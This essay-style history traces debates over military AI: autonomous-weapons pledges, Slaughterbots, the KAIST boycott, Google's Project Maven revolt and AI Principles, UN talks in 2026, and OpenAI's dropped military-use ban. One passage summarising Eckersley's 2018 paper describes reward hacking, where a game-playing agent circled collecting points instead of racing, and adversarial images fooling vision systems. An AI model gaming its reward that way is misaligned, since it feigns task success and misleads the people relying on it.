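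The historical record supports opponents of a treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk quoted the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and could develop. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that inspectors can count and limit weapons, but that AI is a general technology used throughout the economy. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down. A slower race would help whichever country is behind, but that gives China a reason to sign a treaty, which would have no chance if only the leader wanted it.

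Specialists have not settled where the main danger lies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether it comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. An agreement between the United States and China would help much less if small groups could get these weapons.

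The treaty proposal and MAIM both depend on armed forces that can find and disable a data centre in another country. The talk lists the destruction of infrastructure among the possible penalties for breaking the treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Under the treaty, states would agree in advance what justifies an attack, while under MAIM each government would decide for itself, perhaps within days and based on intelligence reports.

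## Pledges against autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2018

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled an arms race over superintelligence, which nobody knew how to build. From 2015, people who worried about that race also warned the public about a nearer one, over weapons that engineers could make from small drones and image recognition software. They asked governments to ban these weapons and later promised not to help build them. But the first known restriction of this period was a private condition that covered much more than autonomous weapons.

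### DeepMind's condition

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build AGI, had close ties to the AI safety community. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

Almost two years later, an audience member at a Royal Television Society event told Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that he had "taken the Yankee dollar". According to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Hassabis answered that Google's leaders had liked the idea of an ethics committee. He added, "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications."

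Accounts differ on the condition restricting Google's use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis mentioned military and intelligence applications. In 2024 Time described a promise that Google would never use the technology for military or surveillance purposes, and in April 2025 Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* gave the scope as "military or weapons purposes". Neither company seems to have published the wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, translation software for an army hospital would have broken the condition.

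DeepMind's founders had also sold the company, which left them little power to hold Google to the promise. In 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter asking their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were Google Cloud customers, cut off any military users of DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep such users out. Three months later Google had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to Time. By the following April, Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. Time suggested that Hassabis could not easily object partly because he wanted to build AGI, and only a few companies had enough computing power for that.

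### The 2015 letter

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on autonomous weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the nonprofit in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was also becoming one of the best-known academics warning about losing control of AI. He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, announced the letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires.

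The number of signatures grew quickly. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to human survival, reported that more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed on the first day. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) counted over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people, including 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. By January 2016, according to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed. The total later passed 34,000. The signatories included Tallinn, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

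The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters that hunt people who fit a description, were "feasible within years, not decades". It called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The letter predicted that they would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

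Such buyers would want them for assassinations, for controlling populations and for killing members of one ethnic group. Russell has since explained that autonomy matters because it lets one person launch a thousand or a million weapons that find their own targets. Killing a million people with rifles takes a large organisation, because someone has to aim each rifle, and members of that organisation may refuse. The software for autonomous weapons costs almost nothing to copy, and cheap weapons that each kill one person become a weapon of mass destruction when launched in such numbers.

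The writers also thought governments had to act soon to prevent a global arms race. They considered one "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, and asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The war in Ukraine has confirmed this argument's point about cost. Both sides build small attack drones by the million, many for a few hundred dollars each, although people still pilot most of them. Nobody seems to have used autonomous weapons to target a particular ethnic group.

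The letter also appealed to researchers' professional interests. It argued that most of them did not want to build AI weapons, or to have others "tarnish their field" by doing so and provoke a public backlash against AI. It compared them with the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong predicted in 2011 that automated weapons would do little to upset the balance between leading militaries. The 2015 letter is compatible with that prediction, because its writers mainly feared what weaker and more reckless buyers would do. The letter does not mention superintelligence, which probably helped it gather signatures, since robotics professors who thought loss of control was science fiction could still sign.

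### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a roughly eight-minute film, and campaigners showed it at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, an executive on a stage demonstrates a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. He boasts that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill politicians from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell tells viewers at the end that the film combines technologies that already exist.

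Millions of people watched it online. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, thought it was misleading. He argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that governments had no reason to mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, and that people could defend themselves with jammers or simple barriers such as netting. He also argued that terrorists would struggle to get military weapons in such numbers or to coordinate an attack with them. Russell and three colleagues from FLI defended the scenario in the same magazine.

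Evidence from Ukraine supports both sides. Troops and towns there hang nets over roads, and the nets stop some drones. But drones still kill many people, and the soldiers who fly them build some from commercial parts, so an attacker would not need to steal drones from an army. The scale of the attack in the film remains speculative.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a research centre on AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The company belonged to a group that made cluster munitions, which many countries ban. The centre's announced projects included AI for command decisions, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. A Korean newspaper had linked the centre to a global competition to develop autonomous arms.

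In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST that Walsh had organised. Russell signed, along with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

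The president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded within hours that KAIST did not intend to develop such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". Walsh and the others called off the boycott five days after announcing it.

The boycott was unusual in having one clear demand, which the university met, but it may not have changed what anyone built. Shin said KAIST had never planned to develop autonomous weapons, and if that was true, the boycott had no such project to stop. The centre stayed open and kept its partner. Command software and object recognition could both be used in a weapon, but working on them did not break KAIST's promise, and the researchers had not asked KAIST to give up defence work.

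### The 2018 pledge

The 2015 letter had asked governments to act but required nothing of its signatories. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, sent the UN another appeal. FLI published a pledge at a conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Its signatories again called for laws, but added that with such laws "currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). They promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

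More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries signed the pledge, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). Signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London, Russell, Bengio and Walsh. DSIAC, a Pentagon information service, noted in *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) that all three DeepMind founders had signed. The month before the pledge, Google had published its own AI principles after a staff revolt.

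The signatories' moral reason was that a decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine", as quoted in WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Their practical reason was close to that of 2015. They feared that a single group could start an arms race, and that the world lacked "the technical tools and global governance systems" to manage one, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute site.

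The moral and practical reasons do not always rule out the same weapons. The moral reason would rule out an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, even if only one country had it and kept it locked up. The practical reason is weak against a large, expensive machine that no terrorist could copy, but it applies to cheap drones even if it is sometimes acceptable for a machine to decide to kill.

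### What the signatories could still do

Both FLI texts concerned only autonomous weapons. The 2015 letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", and said AI could make battlefields safer in many ways. A signatory of the pledge could still write logistics software for an army, analyse its satellite pictures or build a program that ranked targets for an officer to approve. The pledge does not mention defence grants, so a signatory could also take DARPA money for basic research. Kuipers would have refused that money whatever it was for.

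One signatory, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, had promised in 2014 not to build killer robots, but said at the same time that it would keep supplying military customers with machines for jobs such as reconnaissance and logistics.

The word "support" was vaguer. A strict reader could apply it to a company that sells a defence ministry the cloud computing it uses to train an autonomous weapon, or to a researcher who publishes a vision model that a drone maker downloads. FLI set up no body to decide such cases, and a signatory who broke the pledge risked only embarrassment. DeepMind's condition was much broader, and violating it might have been a breach of contract, but the text of the condition was not public.

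### Could states define and verify a ban?

The best-known objection to a ban was that nobody could say exactly what it would cover. The letter's two examples, a quadcopter that hunts people and a missile that flies to a target a person has chosen, are easy to tell apart. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is harder to classify. It circles over an area a person chose and dives on any enemy radar that switches on, so it selects its own target, but it attacks equipment rather than people. The terms "offensive" and "meaningful human control" do not settle whether a ban would cover it, since it can be used to open an invasion or to protect a city's air defences.

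Supporters reply that diplomats write definitions during negotiations, not before them. The treaty on blinding lasers, for instance, bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use other lasers for aiming. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and regulating the rest. Its proposal would ban the film's drones and limit where and for how long the Harpy could operate.

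Verifying a ban is the bigger difficulty, and Goertzel had told US officers in 2009 that no one could enforce one. A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire may need only a software update to fire without it, and an inspector examining the aircraft would see no difference. The 2015 letter warned that these weapons could be built from cheap parts without rare materials, which also means inspectors would have little to track.

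Russell, Tegmark and Walsh mainly wanted a ban to stop arms companies from making autonomous weapons in large numbers, and did not think it had to stop every hobbyist. They argued that mass production is difficult to hide and would be bad for business if the weapons were illegal and despised. This seems right about factories that make a dedicated weapon, but it is less reassuring if an army can legally buy a million piloted drones and add the autonomy during a war.

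### Would autonomous weapons save civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had argued for years that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire at the risk of its own destruction. Arkin did not claim that existing robots could do this, and he favoured a moratorium until they could, but he thought a permanent ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

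Russell and his colleagues replied that Arkin's argument assumes well-behaved owners. If the trained soldiers of democracies break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, it is odd to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those rules. Arkin's claim is about how a careful army would use the weapons, and the 2015 letter is about who else would get them, so both could be right. In that case, the choice between the two positions depends on whether a careful army can have such weapons for long without everyone else getting them too, and the history of small arms suggests it cannot.

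The ICRC objects on other grounds. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that machines making life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology." She also argued that a commander must remain accountable for the use of force, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. A supporter of autonomous weapons could answer that the commander who launches one stays responsible. That answer holds if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do, and it is least convincing for a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for hours.

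### A distraction from loss of control?

Some people in AI safety thought the campaign was aimed at the wrong danger. In 2003 Yudkowsky had dismissed as "ordinary politics" AI that could not rapidly improve itself, a category that includes small drones. *On AI Weapons*, a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be good than bad, and that efforts to oppose them were not justified. Some also worried that officials who came to see AI safety researchers as opponents of the armed forces might ignore their advice about more dangerous systems.

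Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, answered the first point in 2020. He argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction or accidentally start a war between nuclear powers. He also saw them as one of the first cases in which governments had to decide whether to limit a dangerous use of AI, so success would give governments practice and failure would set a bad example.

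The campaign does not seem to have drawn much money away from work on loss of control. In July 2015, the month of the open letter, FLI announced about $7 million for 37 research projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial, most of it from Musk. The campaign's effect on relations with the military is harder to judge. Aguirre's idea of a test is now discouraging for those who want a treaty on superintelligence, because governments are still discussing the simpler problem of autonomous weapons after twelve years.

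### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported this.

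Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the other countries carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted firm rules, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

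The negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under the laws of war, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor excludes a binding instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and one campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger".

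Anna Hehir of FLI expects the weapons to spread in the meantime. She told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or make some of them, which is close to the prediction in her institute's 2015 letter. Campaigners believe armed forces have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. NPR, however, described the drones killing civilians in those places and in Sudan as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

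## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. Google decided to let its Maven contract lapse because thousands of its employees objected to the work. A month later, Google DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. A signatory of the pledge could probably have worked on Maven, because people still decided what to attack. The employees wanted a much broader rule that Google would build no warfare technology.

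### Finding objects in drone video

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than the armed forces could watch. A team of analysts working around the clock analysed only a fraction of one drone's video, and spent much of its time counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Gregory Allen, a defence analyst, described the problem in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, which Dominic Cummings (2019) quoted at length in *On the referendum #31*.

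Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 to automate such tasks. Its six founding members were not experts in AI, so they looked for companies and academics who were. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first models. In early December, about six months after the funding arrived, analysts began using the software on drone missions against Islamic State.

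Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Maven's initial goal was to recognise objects in up to 38 categories. The software marked objects, and analysts decided what they meant. But the work was closer to killing than object recognition suggests, because Maven could also help the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went. Allen acknowledged that analysts can use drone video to judge whether a person is taking part in the fighting and may therefore be a lawful target.

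### What Google sold

Google won its share of the work in September 2017, after what one of its salespeople called a five-month race among AI companies. Internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

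The emails also mention a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, though the wording could refer to the Pentagon's total spending on Maven. The sales team linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services, which led to the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and the Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google unless Google approved. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media" and worried about stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black, from the sales team, expected the news to leak and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google did not.

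Employees found out about Maven in early 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. About a week later, in March, Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo. Google told them it was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, to flag objects in unclassified images for people to review. It said this was "for non-offensive uses only".

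Google supplied more than free software, which the Pentagon could have downloaded without a contract. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that in October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product. It also shows that Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military's help and were considering how to go beyond detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Bryson had defended her Air Force grant partly by pointing out that she published all her code and could not know who used it, whereas Google's engineers knew who would use their work and were adapting it for them.

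### The employees' letter

In a letter printed by IT-Online (2018), Google employees told Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to draft, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by 4 April. The total later reached about 4,000, just under 5% of Google's 85,000 employees.

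The signatories' main moral objection was that they would be helping the US government watch people and perhaps kill them. They did not accept that Google could leave the moral responsibility to its customer. In a passage quoted by CBS News, they also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand" when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They saw Google as different from other contractors because of its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its place in the lives of billions of users.

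These reasons do not depend on whether the software works. Better object recognition might help a drone crew avoid killing bystanders, but an employee who opposed the strikes themselves would still refuse to build it. The argument about trust does not depend on whether drone warfare is wrong, since a company with customers in almost every country has a commercial reason not to be seen as part of one country's armed forces.

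Fortune (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. Some objected to the work, and others to how little Google had told them. One said they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

### The academics' letter

That month the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, published an *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The letter asked Google to end the Maven contract, to promise not to develop military technology or let armed forces use the personal data it held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, who later studied the Pentagon's use of the term "basic research", co-wrote it. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Toby Walsh and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

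Much of the academics' case was about targeted killing. US forces had carried out "signature strikes", in which they attacked unidentified people because their behaviour, seen from the air, looked like that of militants. The academics argued that more accurate image analysis could not solve this problem. A model that correctly identifies four men loading a truck still cannot establish that they are fighters or that killing them is legal.

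They also feared that Maven would lead to autonomous weapons. They expected commanders to reduce or drop human review once they trusted the software. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones. Peter Asaro, another of the letter's writers, told the World Socialist Website (2018) that Maven would need little adaptation to become a target recognition system that could work "without meaningful human control".

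### Where AI safety came in

Asaro worried that people would lose control of decisions to kill, not that they would lose control of an advanced AI. Maven's models could label a truck in a video frame, but they had no goals, and neither the academics nor, as far as is known, the employees claimed that they did.

People in AI safety joined the protest but did not lead it. The clearest case is the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Its *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* told readers how to add their names and argued that a company helping armed forces with a harmless task cannot currently ensure that they will not later use the same program to kill. Some employees of DeepMind, whose founders had ruled out military uses when they sold it to Google in 2014, also protested. In 2018 Bengio objected to military uses of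 AI. He is now one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, but he took up that cause mainly in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not seem to have taken a public position on Maven.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, came closest to a safety argument. In April it warned that AI systems are often hard to control and fail in surprising ways, and that military work could contribute to arms races. It urged any company considering such a contract to ask whether anyone independent would study the risks before and during the project, whether an ethics board could veto parts of it, and whether the military would rule out autonomous offensive weapons. EFF found no public sign that Google had secured any of these safeguards.

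That August, Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, expanded the argument in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for military readers. It began with how easily image recognition could be fooled. Researchers had put markings on a model turtle that made a computer vision system classify it as a rifle, and an enemy could use the same method to disguise a missile launcher or make a school bus look like a military target. Such systems also tended not to detect when an input was unfamiliar. Hacking was another danger, because anyone who took over one automated weapon might be able to take over every weapon running the same code.

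Eckersley also warned about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. His example was a program that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later co-founders of Anthropic, had trained to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race, a failure called reward hacking. Eckersley worried most that the automated systems of rival armed forces would react to each other in ways nobody could predict, and start or escalate a war by accident.

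Maven's models learned from labelled pictures rather than from rewards, so reward hacking was not a reason to oppose the programme in 2018. They were, however, directly exposed to the weakness that led a system to mistake a turtle for a rifle. Eckersley wanted armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection and most command and intelligence roles for the time being, to use it for jobs such as logistics, repairs and cyber defence, and to share their safety research with civilians. He did not ask engineers to refuse all defence work, so a safety researcher who followed his advice could turn down Maven and still accept a military grant to make neural networks harder to fool. The employees' rule against warfare technology might have excluded both.

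Concern about advanced AI did not always lead to opposition to Maven. Cummings, who had run the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, was interested in the alignment problem and discussed it in the post where he praised Maven. He admired the small team for putting new technology into use within months, and wanted governments to learn from it.

### Google's AI Principles

On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. The letter had asked Google to cancel the work already under way, but the company did not.

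A week later Google published its AI Principles. They list four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else with a "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone to injure them
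- surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies built for ends that conflict with generally accepted principles of human rights or international law

Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also promised to follow best practices in AI safety research, test some systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release.

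The employees had asked Google not to build any warfare technology, but the ban on weapons in its principles left room for interpretation. It is not clear that the principles would have excluded Maven. Google had always maintained that the software was for non-offensive uses, and a lawyer could argue that its principal purpose was to save analysts' time. The word "implementation" in the ban might cover a system that analysts used to find people for a drone to strike, but Google would decide that for itself, since nobody outside the company could enforce the principles.

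Google's AI principles still had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Some Microsoft employees asked their company to withdraw too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company should support the people who defend the country and take part in the debate about using the technology responsibly. Microsoft won the contract in 2019.

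### Arguments for staying

Greig (2018) reported in *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* that Google defended its work by saying the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work. After the company withdrew, its critics argued that withdrawing was itself irresponsible.

Allen made this case in Nature in CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018). He wrote that armed forces would adopt AI as inevitably as they had adopted electricity, and that they needed talented researchers, including Google's, to stay "on the right side of ethical lines". He called refusals like Google's "a great moral hazard". Economists use "moral hazard" to describe taking risks because somebody else will bear the consequences. Allen seems to have meant that Google's employees could avoid complicity while soldiers and civilians lived with whatever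 the Pentagon built without them.

Work, who had founded Maven, also spoke of moral hazard. According to OODA Loop, he said Google should also consider the American lives that AI could save. He asked why the employees had not complained about the company's AI research in China, where the government expects civilian research to serve the armed forces. At most, this comparison shows that the employees were inconsistent, but some of them did protest that August after learning that Google was developing a censored search engine for China.

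The wider worry was that democracies would fall behind if their best engineers refused to help them. Allen noted that the United States and its allies were losing their monopoly on technologies such as stealth aircraft, and that Russia and China also expected to base their future military power on AI. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos said that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is in trouble". This applies the arms race argument to a single company. The argument is weaker for one contract than for a state's armed forces as a whole, because the Pentagon had other bidders for Maven and Amazon was already doing some related work.

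But the existence of other bidders also supports Allen, because a refusal then mostly changes who does the work. Even Eckersley accepted that governments could turn to companies that were less accountable than Google to the public or to their own engineers. It is uncertain whether Google would have been more careful. When the story broke in March 2018, more than four months after its engineers had visited Beale, the company said it was still developing "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning. A company gains influence by staying in a project only if it knows what to insist on and can leave if it does not get it. Objections from employees led Google to work out what it would refuse to do.

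### The survey of AI professionals

Newspapers presented Maven as evidence of a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, tested whether this rift existed by surveying AI professionals. CSET started in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its report on the survey, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), takes both halves of its title from respondents' answers.

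About 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies received a survey by email between March and May 2020, and 160 (4%) replied. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. The benefit respondents chose most often was interesting problems. The most common drawback was discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work.

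Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Each read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Most respondents said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research. Very few said they would resign or protest publicly over any of the contracts, and those who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it.

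Aiken and colleagues called their results a first step, because people who answer a survey about the Pentagon may differ from those who ignore it. The groups in the experiment were also small. The 42% who would work on the headsets, for example, were eight people out of 19. None of the five contracts involved finding targets or analysing drone video, so the survey cannot show how many people would have refused to work on Maven. According to CSET, another survey also found that most technology workers were comfortable with Pentagon projects, which adds support to the general result.

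The survey is consistent with the revolt. If about a quarter of AI professionals dislike defence work and few of them would protest, a petition signed by 5% of the workforce is roughly what one would expect. Google gave way to a minority, probably because AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, and because $15 million mattered little to a company of its size.

### Maven after Google

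The Pentagon added $100 million to Maven in the month after the story broke, and other contractors took over Google's work. One was Palantir, a data analysis company that openly supports the armed forces. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence on a single screen. The Pentagon later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

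In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The academics had been right to expect this use, and Google's phrase "non-offensive uses" no longer described the programme. The academics had also expected commanders to let human review lapse. The official said that people still checked what the AI proposed, but this is little evidence of how carefully an analyst with hundreds of proposals looks at each one.

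In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, says the company responded by cracking down on internal communication. It closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, through which employees had first learned of Maven. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to build weapons.

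## OpenAI ends its ban on military use, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while Google employees were still protesting against Maven. It was then a nonprofit laboratory, founded in 2015 by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others to develop AGI safely, and it had nothing to sell to a military. By the end of 2024, it had removed a ban on military use from its rules and partnered with a weapons maker on defences against drones.

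### The Charter

In the Charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also worried about a race in which developers had no time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first.

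The Charter does not mention armed forces, weapons or governments, and its two tests are hard to apply to a defence contract. An air strike harms the people it hits, but it hardly harms humanity as a whole. The power a contract concentrates could range from very little, for software that speeds up an army's paperwork, to a great deal, for AGI under one army's control. The word "unduly" is also open to interpretation. Someone who fears an authoritarian state with AGI could read the promise as a reason to help the Pentagon, and OpenAI's executives later argued something close to this.

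### The ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's usage policy was more specific. The version that took effect in February 2023, *Usage policies* (2023), prohibited "Activity that has high risk of physical harm". Its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

It is doubtful that OpenAI enforced the ban. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures and maps for the US armed forces, speculated openly about giving ChatGPT to its analysts. When The Intercept asked OpenAI about the agency in May 2023, the company would not answer (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023).

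Five months later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented slides to Pentagon staff on how they could use ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance. The slides came from a US Space Force training seminar in Los Angeles, according to *Microsoft pitched OpenAI to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool*, Progressive Hub's reprint of another Intercept report. Microsoft resold OpenAI's models, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's policy bound customers who bought them through Microsoft. By January 2024 some military personnel also appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. There is no known case of OpenAI cutting off a military user under the ban.

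### The edit of 10 January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the whole policy and removed the words "military and warfare". It now told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It also prohibited injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The change log it still publishes with its *Usage policies* (2026) mentions only clearer rules and more guidance for particular services in that day's entry. The change was easy to miss in such a large rewrite. Brice Bai described the new policies in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Bai wrote that OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists and rephrased the old ones with added examples, but did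 not mention the military.

Suppose an analyst at a military intelligence agency wants ChatGPT to summarise 200 reports about an armed group. The natural reading of OpenAI's old policy was that this was banned, because the agency is part of the military and the reports are about fighting. The policy listed "military and warfare" as an activity with a high risk of physical harm, although a lawyer might have argued that summarising a document carries no such risk. The policy's ban on "High risk government decision-making" might also have ruled this out if officials meant to act on the summary.

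Under the new policy the analyst could probably go ahead, because a summary is not a weapon and does not itself injure anyone. But if the summary included the address where the group's commander sleeps, a planner could use it to choose a target for that night. The same request and answer would then be a step towards killing someone. OpenAI did not say whether its rule against harming others covered such indirect uses.

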